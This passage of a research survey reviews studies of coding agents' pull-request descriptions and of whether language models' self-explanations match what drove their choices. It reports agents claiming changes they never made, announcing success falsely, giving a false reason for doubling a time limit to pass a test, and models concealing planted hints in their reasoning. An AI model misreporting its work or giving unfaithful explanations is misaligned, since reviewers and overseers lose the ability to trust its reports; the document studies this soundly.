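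The researchers used more than 4,500 ADRs from 750 repositories. They gave each of four models the title of an ADR and asked for the full text. Depending on the test, the model also saw no earlier records, all of them, the first few, the latest few, or the few most similar in content to the title.

Every model did better when given earlier records. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, BLEU rose from 0.019 with no earlier records to 0.076 with all of them and 0.087 with the latest three. BERTScore rose less, from 0.820 to 0.842 and 0.844 respectively. The texts also became shorter. Gemini's were about twice as long as people's without earlier records, but only about 30% longer with the latest three. The first few records helped less than the latest few. The researchers recommend giving a model the last three to five records, and looking up similar ones when a decision affects many parts of a system. Looking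 up similar records showed no advantage in the average scores, so they based that recommendation on an informal look at some of the output.

The latest few records and the full history nearly tied partly because they were often the same files. The average repository had about six ADRs, and for the first six records of any project, the last five include every earlier record. The result is therefore weaker evidence about projects with long histories, where the choice matters most.

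A model can also raise its score by imitating earlier records. Suppose it had to write Ana's ADR 7 from the title, "Login sessions in the database", and the six records before it. It could copy the team's headings and usual length, and write sensibly about restarts and extra queries. But unless one of the six mentioned the contract with the clinics, the model could not know about the one-minute limit that ruled out the signed cookie. It would have to leave the context section thin or fill it with plausible guesses, which a maintainer would read as a description of the actual circumstances.

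The researchers acknowledged that they were measuring "replication fidelity", not quality. This can also make a model look worse than it is. If Ana had written only "see the wiki", a model that produced a complete and accurate record would have scored badly.

### Documenting a design as if it had been rational

Some software engineers have long held that a record need not follow the actual course of a decision. Parnas and Clements (1986) argued for this in *A rational design process: How and why to fake it*. They described an ideal process in which programmers derive a program from its requirements, much as mathematicians derive theorems from axioms in a published proof. They argued that nobody will successfully design a real product that way, but that a team can write the documents the ideal process would have produced and keep them up to date, so that the design appears to have followed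 it. They argued that these documents help people review the design, write the code and maintain the program.

This needn't be dishonest, as the comparison with proofs shows. A reader can check each step of a proof to see whether the theorem is true, and the mathematician's abandoned attempts would only get in the way. Likewise, if a model writes that the contract requires the site to end a stolen session within a minute, a maintainer can check the contract. To this extent, the case for faking a rational process also supports rationale written by a model.

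Parnas and Clements's argument doesn't support everything that models now write. They wanted a team to write its documents while developing the software, and considered these much more valuable than the usual "afterthought" documentation. A model that explains a finished repository produces the afterthought kind.

Designers who tidy up their story still know what happened. Ana can leave a false start out of the documents and still describe it when an investigator asks, but a model that was given only the documents has no other information to draw on.

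Faking a rational design process can also test the design. *Rational design process*, a University of Washington lecture slide, calls the practice "revisionist history" and adds that if designers can't construct a rational account, their design lacks clarity. A team that has a model write the account may miss that warning, because the model may produce a fluent account of a muddled design. Nobody has shown how often this happens. Zhou and colleagues used only decisions that people had accepted, agreed on or voted for, so they did not find out whether the models would defend bad decisions as readily.

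### A good reason in place of the real one

Many decisions have causes that have little to do with merit. The developer may have had a release due on Friday, always done it that way, or copied an example without thinking about it. People seldom write these causes down, so a model that searches the documents will seldom find them. A model asked for the rationale may also look for merits, and almost any decision that has lasted has some, whether or not they were the reason for it.

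A language model asked why a program from 1990 stores years as two characters would probably answer that memory was expensive. That is a well-known reason for the practice, but memory was no longer expensive by 1990. The programmer may have just done what everyone did, in which case the model's answer would be wrong about this program.

The difference matters to a maintainer. If the field is short because memory is tight, she should measure the memory before lengthening it, but if it is short out of habit, she only needs to worry about other programs that share the data. She can infer from "we ran out of time" that the author might have welcomed a better solution, whereas an argument about simplicity is a reason to leave the code alone. When a good reason replaces the real one, an accidental choice looks deliberate, and Nygard's new developer will accept a decision that nobody meant to defend.

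People who reconstruct rationale do this too, and Lee warned about the writer's bias. But a colleague who was there may remember the deadline, and one who wasn't can say that she doesn't know. A model can also give that answer if its instructions allow it, but it doesn't do so reliably. Of the 50 commits used to test Argus, 25 had no recorded need, and Argus supplied one for nine of those 25.

To measure how often a model replaces the real reason for a decision with a better one, researchers would need to know the real reason from another source, such as interviews on the day of the decision. Such evidence is hard to get for people's past decisions. For a model's own choices, an experimenter can instead change the circumstances and see whether the choice changes.

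Until someone does this for people's decisions, the links that the three programmers asked for are a reader's best protection. A link from a stated need to a comment that somebody wrote before the commit shows that the concern existed at the time, although it may not have determined the decision. Without such a link, the reader can still judge whether the need justifies the code, but she has no grounds for believing that it is why the code was written.

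## What coding agents write about their own changes in public repositories

Argus and the models that Zhou and colleagues tested explained decisions that people had made. Coding agents also explain their own changes, and at length. *Agent or Human?* (2026) compared agents' and people's commit messages within the same repositories. In a typical repository, the median message was 73 words for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 10 for people. Researchers have had plenty of text to compare with the code.

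### The AIDev dataset

Most of the evidence comes from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub by 1 August 2025. The agents are OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, for which the dataset also includes the code changes, comments and reviews.

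Codex opened 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests and Claude Code only 459, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), so an average over the whole set mostly reflects Codex. People also used the agents differently. Maintainers assigned issues to Copilot, which then opened pull requests by itself, while developers ran Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly from their own tools.

Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) explained in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* that they found the pull requests for an earlier version by searching for traces that the agents leave, such as Devin's account name, a branch name beginning "codex/", or the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". The search misses pull requests where the developer deleted that line. A developer may also have edited a description before submitting it, so some of the words may not be the agent's.

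The earliest pull requests in AIDev date from December 2024, but Codex was not released until May 2025. Stronger agents have since replaced all the agents in the dataset. For example, *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are more than a year newer than anything in AIDev. The error rates below are for agents from mid-2025 and may not hold for newer ones.

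### Descriptions that do not match the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, measured how often an agent's description is badly at odds with its change. They used 23,247 closed pull requests from the smaller AIDev set and gave each a score between 0 and 1:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

*Scope* measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. *File type* measures whether the agent changed the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. *Task type* measures whether the wording fits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix". If s is below 0.61, the description counts as highly inconsistent.

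Suppose an agent fixes a fault that kept login sessions alive too long on the dental clinics' site. Its description says it corrected the expiry check and added tests, but it added no tests. With invented scores of 0.9 for scope, 0 for file type and 1 for task type, s = 0.27 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.57, and the description is flagged. If the agent adds the tests, the file-type score rises to 1 and s to 0.97.

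A file-type score of 0 always leads to a flag, because the other two parts add up to at most 0.60. A 0 for scope or task type alone doesn't always do so, since the remaining parts can reach 0.70. The score is therefore good at catching a description that mentions a kind of file the agent never touched. But if the agent claims to have fixed two faults in one file and has fixed only one, the score can miss the false claim, because the length, file type and wording can all still look right.

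Gong and colleagues flagged 406 descriptions, or 1.7%. To check the score, two of them read 600 pull requests and labelled each description as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. On this sample the score had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548, so about a quarter of the flagged descriptions were not clearly misaligned, and nearly half of the misaligned descriptions were not flagged. If these rates hold across the full dataset, about 301 of the 406 flags were correct and about 550 descriptions were misaligned, which is 2.4% of the pull requests.

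Even 2.4% may be too low. The published rates imply that the score flagged 31 descriptions in the sample, 23 of them correctly, and that 42 descriptions were misaligned in total. The score flagged 5% of the sample but only 1.7% of the full set, so low scores were overrepresented in the sample. Among the 569 descriptions it did not flag, the score missed 19 that were misaligned. If it missed the same proportion in the full set, the true rate would be about 4.6%. That is probably too high, because the researchers picked the sample to cover the whole range of scores, so the unflagged part probably leaned towards low scores too. Their validation is consistent with a rate of about 2% to 5%, not counting descriptions that were only partly wrong.

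The rate differed greatly between agents.

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Merged, if flagged | Merged, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |

Copilot opened 12% of the pull requests and 58% of the flagged ones. Claude Code's rate is based on two flagged descriptions, so it could easily have been zero or several times higher.

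The researchers then classified the faults in 432 descriptions they had judged partly or wholly misaligned. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming changes the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were generic or unfinished.

Among Copilot's faulty descriptions, 74% listed changes that did not exist. Some of these may have been plans that the agent never carried out. The researchers advise reviewers to check that the pull request contains any changes at all, and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so evidently some agents opened the pull request and described the work before doing it. Maintainers merged only eight of Copilot's 234 flagged pull requests, which would make sense if many were unfinished. An unfulfilled plan is less worrying than a false report of finished work, but either will mislead someone who reads only the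 description.

Maintainers merged 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot's pull requests; without them, the figures are 62% and 82%. In a regression that controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, flagged pull requests were still less likely to be merged. But a maintainer will reject an unfinished change whatever its description says, so the gap doesn't show how much the description mattered.

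Flagged pull requests also took longer to merge, 55.8 hours on average against 16.0, but the 55.8-hour average depends heavily on three pull requests. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 flagged pull requests that maintainers merged, and those 112 averaged about 34 hours. The other three must have averaged around five weeks.

### Agents compared with people

Gong and colleagues had no human pull requests in their data, so they could not say whether people describe their changes better than agents do. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) compared samples of 647 agent and 571 human pull requests.

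For single commits, Pham and Ghaleb had an older language model write a message from the code change alone, then measured how close the real message came to it in meaning. Agents' messages had a median score of 0.72 and people's 0.68. GPT-4o also graded the messages, giving agents a median of 4 out of 10 and people 2. For whole pull requests, Pham and Ghaleb compared the description with the commit messages, and people scored slightly higher than agents, 0.88 to 0.86. They concluded that agents describe individual commits precisely but struggle to combine them into a coherent summary.

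The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is thin. The difference is small, and the measure doesn't use the code. A description that only repeats the commit messages scores very well, so the higher human score could reflect better summaries or more repetition. A description may even lose points for stating the need for a change, since Sun and colleagues found that people seldom put this in commit messages. The commit-level measure may favour the agents because it gives higher scores to messages that resemble a model's, and models write the agents' messages.

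*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 24,014 agent and 5,081 human pull requests. The agents' descriptions matched the code slightly more closely than the humans' did on all four measures used, two of shared vocabulary and two of similar meaning. On one of the measures of meaning, the median was 0.830 for agents and 0.807 for humans.

These researchers included only pull requests that maintainers had merged, which leaves out most of the descriptions that Gong and colleagues flagged. Similarity of meaning is also a weak test of accuracy. "Corrected the expiry check and added tests" is close in meaning to a change that corrects the expiry check, even if the change adds no tests. Gong and colleagues tried a similarity measure as an alternative to their own score. It flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8% of its flags in the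 validation sample were correct.

Agents' descriptions therefore match the subject of the change about as closely as people's do. None of these studies counted false claims in both groups, a comparison that would help a reviewer decide whom to believe.

### Styles of description and how reviewers responded

Agents also differ in how they present a change. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida et al., 2026) analysed all 33,596 pull requests in the smaller AIDev set. Codex was the only agent that often used headings and lists. Claude Code and Copilot both wrote long descriptions, Claude Code's with emojis and Copilot's with blocks of code. Cursor wrote mostly plain text and was unusually polite.

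Cursor's pull requests were polite but still drew the highest share of negative comments. Reviewers wrote their longest and most positive comments on Claude Code's pull requests, and commented most often on Copilot's. Maintainers merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests, 65.2% of Cursor's and 43.0% of Copilot's.

Watanabe and colleagues found that pull requests with more structured descriptions got faster responses and were finished sooner. They suggested that clear organisation may help reviewers understand a change, but also that the structured pull requests may have contained easier changes. The second explanation looks stronger. The structured descriptions came mainly from Codex, and half of Codex's pull requests were finished within 0.02 hours (just over a minute). Few people could have read a description carefully in that time. In many cases, the developer who gave Codex the task had probably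 already decided she wanted the change and merged it herself.

Many descriptions may have had no reader except the person who ran the agent. Only 7,408 of the 33,596 pull requests received a comment from a reviewer, and *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review. Figures on reviewers' responses therefore cover only the minority of pull requests that received comments, and what those reviewers did may not match how much they say they trust agents.

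### Reasons in security-related commit messages

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) looked for reasons, which none of the measures so far does. The researchers selected 675 security-related pull requests from the smaller AIDev set and used a program to classify their 2,823 commit messages. The program was trained on messages that Tian and colleagues had labelled by hand, so it used their generous definition of a reason. One of the researchers checked 339 of its classifications and found 93.2% of them correct.

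The study found that 70.4% of the messages gave both what had changed and why. Tian and colleagues found 56% for messages written by people, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because their sample covered every kind of change, while this one covered security fixes. The reason for a security fix is usually obvious, and naming the weakness in the message is enough to state it.

Overall, messages that gave both were less likely to belong to an accepted pull request, at 45.6% against 58.0% for the rest. However, the results for each agent suggest that this gap doesn't mean explaining a change is useless or harmful.

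| Agent | Messages | Gave what and why | Accepted, if both given | Accepted, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 1,275 | 71% | 45.6% | 48.1% |
| Devin | 910 | 79% | 36.9% | 54.0% |
| Claude Code | 271 | 69% | 59.6% | 60.2% |
| OpenAI Codex | 227 | 31% | 95.8% | 88.5% |
| Cursor | 140 | 68% | 47.4% | 44.4% |

Codex seldom gave a reason, yet maintainers accepted almost everything it wrote. Its messages make up 19% of the group without both elements but only 4% of the group with them, which raises the first group's acceptance rate. If both groups had the same mix of agents, the rates would be about 48% and 54%, a gap half the original size.

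Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from Devin. The percentages are based on messages, not pull requests, so a rejected pull request with 20 commits weighs 20 times as much as one with a single commit. Devin's 910 messages came from only 164 pull requests, and a few long rejected ones could have lowered its figure considerably. Nearly a third of its rejected pull requests had been closed for inactivity, which is little evidence of what anyone thought of the messages. Rabbi and colleagues conclude only that better messages don't consistently raise acceptance, and their data don't support a stronger claim.

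### Why merge rates are hard to interpret

The same difficulty affects every comparison of merge rates, because people give different agents different work in different projects. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 agent pull requests in popular Python projects. Maintainers merged 90% of Codex's and 76% of Claude Code's. Adjusting for differences between repositories reversed the order, with estimates of 73.5% for Codex and 84.3% for Claude Code, but the adjusted difference was too uncertain to show that Claude Code was ahead.

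Pooling data across projects can also hide a difference between agents and people. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests from Java projects that had both agent-involved and human-only pull requests. Across all the projects, 60.1% of the pull requests with agent involvement changed test code, compared with 59.4% of those by people alone. Within the same project and for changes of equal size, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times as high for pull requests with agent involvement. Neither Pham and Ghaleb nor Ogenrwot and Businge compared descriptions within the same project, so the small differences they found between agents and people could grow, vanish or reverse in such a comparison.

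Maintainers often don't say why they reject a pull request. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that, in a sample read by hand, 33.1% of the rejected pull requests showed no reason for the decision, and only 35.7% were clear failures by the agent. Among the rejected security changes, 38.8% had no explanation. Maintainers can close a pull request without comment in one click, and they are under the same pressure as the architects in Tang's survey.

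### Whether the stated reason is true

A description could pass every check in these studies and still give a false reason. One example is the description from the agent that doubled a time limit to pass a test but wrote that it was helping users on slow connections. The description is a suitable length, mentions the right file and sounds like a bug fix, so Gong and colleagues' score for it would be high. It is close in meaning to the code change. It also gives both a "what" and a "why", so the program Rabbi and colleagues used would rate it as good.

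Two later studies come closer to testing reasons. *Below the Stopwatch* (2026) examined AIDev pull requests described as making Python programs faster through a specific mechanism, such as fewer operating system calls. The researchers ran each program before and after the change to check whether the mechanism had occurred. When the program did become faster, low-level measurements changed as expected in 48.8% of cases for mechanisms named in the description, compared with 28.7% for mechanisms that were not. The claims were therefore somewhat informative, but a reviewer who accepted them all would often have been wrong about why the program was faster. Claims the agent had backed with a benchmark were confirmed more often than those backed by reasoning alone.

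*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected 339 inaccurate claims from agents' reports on their own work. The paper calls a report "unfaithful" if it misstates the work, regardless of why the agent made its choices. Overstated success made up 69.3% of the claims. For example, one agent announced "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. Another 12.4% were faulty technical explanations, including causes that the agent had not established. These percentages cover only claims already known to be wrong, so they don't show how often agents' explanations are wrong.

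Both studies test whether an explanation is correct about the program, which is what a maintainer needs from a justification. If an agent says its change reduces calls to the operating system, she can reject that argument when the number of calls didn't fall. Even when it did fall, she doesn't know whether the agent made the change for that reason, which neither study tested.

A repository can't show why an agent made a change, because it records only what the agent did on one occasion. To find out, someone would have to run the agent again under different conditions, as *Fixed or Deleted?* did for another purpose. It asked agents to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited the code in all 25 runs. When it also had an automatic checker, which found nothing that needed fixing, it left the code alone in all 25. The agent most likely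 made the unnecessary edits because someone had asked for a fix and it had no indication that none was needed. If it had described such an edit as a simplification, the description might have been true of the code, but a reader of the repository couldn't have discovered why the agent made the edit.

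## Experiments on whether a model's stated reasons match what drove its choice

An experimenter can find out why an agent made a choice by changing one thing in its situation and running it again. If the choice changes, that thing helped drive it, and she can check whether the agent mentioned it in its explanation. Researchers call this a *counterfactual test* because it shows what the agent would have done if the facts had been different.

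Suppose Ana's team asks a coding agent to store the login sessions. The agent picks the in-memory cache and writes in its pull request that the cache is faster than the database. The repository also happens to contain a cache client, a piece of code for talking to a cache, which somebody added earlier for another purpose. An experimenter suspects that the agent picked the cache because the client was already there. She makes several versions of the task and runs the agent 20 times on each, since it may choose differently from one run to the next. These results are invented:

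| Version of the task | Runs in which the agent picked the cache |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 |
| An unrelated file has a new name | 18 of 20 |
| The repository has no cache client | 3 of 20 |
| The instructions state that speed doesn't matter | 17 of 20 |

Removing the client changed the choice in most runs, while removing the need for speed had almost no effect. Renaming the file tests whether the agent changes its choice after any small edit. The explanation is unfaithful because it named a reason that made little difference and left out one that made a large difference.

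The stated reason may still be a sound justification, because the cache is faster. But if the team later removes its cache client, a maintainer who trusts the description might write a new one to keep the speed, although speed had little to do with the choice.

The result applies to the 20 runs as a group. About three of the 18 would probably have ended with the cache anyway, and the experimenter can't tell which. Deleting the client both removed an example for the agent to imitate and made the cache more work to add. To separate these effects, she would need another version of the repository, perhaps one with a client that the agent can read but can't reuse.

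*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in its own experiment, which planted an expert's opinion in the prompt. Switching the opinion to another option also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain. In some trials the model had resisted the expert, but the experimenters still asked it to explain the expert's answer, so it could only argue for a choice it hadn't made rather than report its own decision.

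### Planted hints and mental arithmetic

The best-known early tests used planted cues of this kind. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggested answer, and found that models could change their answers to fit the cue without mentioning it in their explanations. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) found that reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, also often used a hint without mentioning it in that chain of thought.

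In 2025, Anthropic also traced the computation inside one of its Claude models as it added two numbers. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones and carrying the one.

These results established that a model can give a fluent but false account of its own reasoning, though they are less useful for measuring how often current models do so. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that tests with planted cues become less informative as models improve, because better models are seldom swayed by the cue. They quote Anthropic's 2025 model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admitted it had no viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness.

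### Explanations that help an observer predict

Mayne and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient with a certain age, blood pressure and type of chest pain has heart disease. Each model answered and explained its answer. They then chose a second patient from the same dataset, differing from the first in at most two features, and had another model, the *predictor*, guess what the original model would answer for that patient.

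The predictor guessed the model's answer about the second patient twice. The first time, it was given both patients' details and the model's answer about the first patient. The second time, it was also given the model's explanation for that answer. If the explanation stressed the first patient's age and the second patient was 20 years younger, the predictor had reason to guess a different answer. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predictors.

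They scored the explanations by *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanations and 76% with them. They gained 0.76 − 0.70 = 0.06 out of a possible 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, so the NSG is 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20, and the explanations closed a fifth of the gap to perfect prediction. A rise from 90% to 96% is also six points, but its NSG is 0.60 because the largest possible gain was ten points. A negative NSG means the explanations made prediction worse.

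All 18 models had a positive NSG overall, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. They helped most on a diabetes dataset, where the average NSG was 42.8%, and least on moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one group of people or another, where it was 6.0%.

Part of the shortfall arises because a model that answers the same question differently on different runs can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that even a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of 77.8%. The explanations reached 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

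About 5% to 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. Very small models had the highest rates, and most of the larger ones were between 6% and 9%. In one of the driving dilemmas, GPT-5.2 could continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued, and explained that when the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in the same dilemma.

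For example, an agent might say it rejected a library because "the project avoids new dependencies", then add a different library an hour later. The stated principle would justify the first decision, but it can't have been the only reason for it.

### What an outside explainer can do

An explanation could help with prediction simply because it contains sensible reasoning about heart disease, no matter which model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The second model had received the same question but had no access to how the first model reached its answer.

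| Models explained | NSG with their own explanations | NSG with an outsider's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better than outsiders' in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The difference is statistically solid but small. In the table, the outsiders' explanations delivered about nine tenths of the benefit.

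An outsider's explanation can only justify the first model's answer, because the outsider doesn't know how that model reached it. A good justification can therefore provide most of the predictive value of these self-explanations. This makes sense if models usually classify patients for the ordinary medical reasons, since anyone who states those reasons will help the predictor. But a high NSG is then weaker evidence than it first appears that an explanation accurately describes how the model decided. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict behaviour, which is a looser standard than naming the considerations that drove the choice.

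Even the remaining tenth may not come from a model observing its own reasoning. Earlier researchers had seen a sign of introspection in models that learned to predict labels computed from their own internal activity. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined those experiments and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. When the researchers scrambled the labels so that the meaning of the text no longer helped, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

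Singh and colleagues also point out that a model might predict its own behaviour better than outsiders can just by repeating the same computation. A person who doesn't know why she always picks the window seat can still predict that she will pick it next time. A reviewer may not care where a correct prediction comes from, but it doesn't show that the agent has examined how it made the decision.

### Causes that nobody would guess

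Unlike real requests, the questions in these datasets list every feature that could matter. In a real request, the cause of a model's behaviour can be something no reader would think of. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a program built to find such causes. It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and picks out unexpected behaviour. For each case, another model edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and collects new responses to see which edits stop the behaviour.

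In one case, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing a function, randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from zero to one less than its first parameter, then adds the second, so with 10 and 2 it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and some version of this mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30. Gemma had inferred the range from the names "max" and "min" instead of from the arithmetic.

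In another case, a model converting a program to MATLAB, a language for numerical work, replaced the user's data with a sine wave. The model turned out to have a strong tendency to plot sine waves in MATLAB. It did so in response to other MATLAB requests too, but never in R or JavaScript.

An appendix to the paper reports that models' own explanations, without special training, did not help a predictor in these cases, contrary to what Mayne and colleagues found. The choice of cases probably explains much of the disagreement. CHIVE looks for surprising behaviour, while Mayne and colleagues used ordinary classification questions, for which the obvious reasons are often the right ones. If so, a model's explanation is less reliable the harder the reason is to guess, even though readers then need the explanation more.

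Karvonen and colleagues also gave a predictor three kinds of tool that read a model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions. The tools often picked up both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the connection between them. Models trained on the results of these experiments did become better at predicting whether an edit would change their behaviour, even for prompts from a new source. The paper, three of whose four authors work at Anthropic, also reports that many behaviours of reasoning models have causes that are hard to predict, even from a visible chain of thought.

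### Reports that follow the wording

Agents also make statements about themselves that aren't reasons for a choice, such as "I'm now confident that this works". Szeider (2026) tested such statements in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*. He uses *semantic invariance* to mean that a model's report on its own state should stay the same when only the wording around a task changes.

He gave four models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, a form that rejected every submission with a new error. With every action, the model had to rate its "aversiveness" from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). The model could also use a tool that, according to its description, would clear accumulated strain and return the system to a neutral state. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete.

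After a model used the tool, its rating fell by 1.17 points on average, although the form was still impossible and no run succeeded. A tool that only checked the system's status had a much smaller effect. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the reply neutral, the ratings fell by 1.29 points, so the description alone was enough to lower them. He also told the models to ignore such language and report only on their progress, but the effect persisted in two of the four models.

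Szeider and Mayne and colleagues tested different things, so their results conflict less directly than the title of Szeider's study suggests. A distress rating isn't a reason for a decision, and it doesn't predict anything an observer could check. Szeider also acknowledges that the ratings may accurately reflect some internal state that the wording had changed. The useful result for engineers is that a description written by someone else can alter what a model reports about itself. If an agent runs a tool called "deep verification" and then reports that it is confident, some of that confidence may come from the tool's name. Szeider did not test this, but renaming the tool would be an easy way to do so.

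### Whether the tests suit language models

In July 2026, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argued in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the usual faithfulness tests don't suit language models' self-explanations. Most of these tests remove or change part of the input and check whether the output changes. They come from research on simpler models, and the paper gives three reasons why they may fail on self-explanations.

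A language model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs, so a changed answer may be due to chance. Trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can also change an answer without revealing much about the reasons for it. And a model may rely on what it learned in training instead of the evidence in the prompt, in which case removing the words that its explanation cites might not change the answer.

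The experimenter with the cache client can answer the first two objections, because she ran each version 20 times and included a harmless edit for comparison. The objections do apply to experiments that use a single run and no such control. The third objection is weaker, and Herrewijnen and colleagues partly concede it. If a model claims to have relied on certain words but gives the same answer without them, that is a sign its explanation was unfaithful.

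A choice is harder to test when either of two reasons would have been enough to produce it. Suppose the agent would have picked the cache for its speed alone or for the existing client alone. Removing either reason doesn't change the choice, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither mattered. She has to remove both to see the effect, and with ten possible reasons there are 45 pairs to try.

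Herrewijnen and colleagues exclude prediction tests in a footnote, so their paper doesn't directly address Mayne and colleagues' study. Some of its objections don't apply to that study, which compared real patients rather than altered sentences. Its objection about chance does apply, because each model answered each question only once. Mayne and colleagues allowed for this by estimating how much randomness had lowered the scores of two of the models.

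As an alternative, Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, and that researchers measure whether these explanations lead to better decisions. But they insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That rule is right for an investigator but too strict for a maintainer, who can check the agent's argument herself.

### Choices that come before their reasons

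Agents usually write a pull request description after they have written the code. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes experiments in which the explanation also came after the choice, using games where a model was supposed to hold a secret choice. In one version, the researchers let sampling, the partly random step by which a model picks its next word, determine the choice, then added it to the model's context. The model's explanations fit whichever choice had come up. In a control, the researchers put both a choice and a reason for it into the context beforehand, and the model repeated that reason.

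The control shows that models don't always invent their explanations, since the model identified the real reason when there was one to find. But it also gave an explanation when the choice was partly due to chance, and a reader would have had trouble telling the two kinds of explanation apart.

A chain of thought comes before the action, so it ought to be better evidence than an explanation given afterward. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured when a decision forms during the chain. The agent, an open model named gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small maze where it had to collect a key and unlock a door. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction immediately.

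The model's pick typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. The researchers could identify where the text announced a direction in 753 decisions, and in all but one of them the pick had already settled. The median lead was 523 tokens (words or parts of words). So the model wrote as if it were still deciding for a few hundred words after the point where it would have given the same answer.

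When Okcu and colleagues transplanted the beginning of the reasoning from one decision into another and forced the model to answer early, its choices followed the transplanted text. The early reasoning could therefore steer the action, while much of the later reasoning may only have supported a preference that was already fixed. The experiment covered one small model in one maze, and forcing an early answer may not reveal exactly what the model would have done otherwise. But it suggests that a reader looking for the reason behind a choice should not go straight to the sentence that announces it.

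### What coding agents follow

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closest to the question about the cache client. They studied what drives a coding agent's choice between two working ways of writing the same thing, such as whether a web service should send a task's ID as a number or as text. They ran 5,625 trials with four agents, two based on Claude models and two on GPT models.

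The main experiments used a small program with six files, three that handled tasks and three that handled projects. The agent had to add a seventh, which also handled tasks. The researchers varied the approach used in the existing files but kept the required behaviour the same, so any change in the agent's choice must have come from the existing code or from chance.

When the researchers removed all six files, the agents agreed on a default for each of the six choices studied and followed it in 359 of 360 trials. When all six files did the opposite of these defaults, the agents followed the files, again in 359 of 360 trials. However, the instructions told the agents to follow the existing code's conventions, so they were partly doing as they were told. In four real open-source projects, without guidance about the choice, they still copied the nearby code in all 945 error-handling cases that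 the researchers could classify. For another choice, the format of responses, they did so in 355 of 417 cases.

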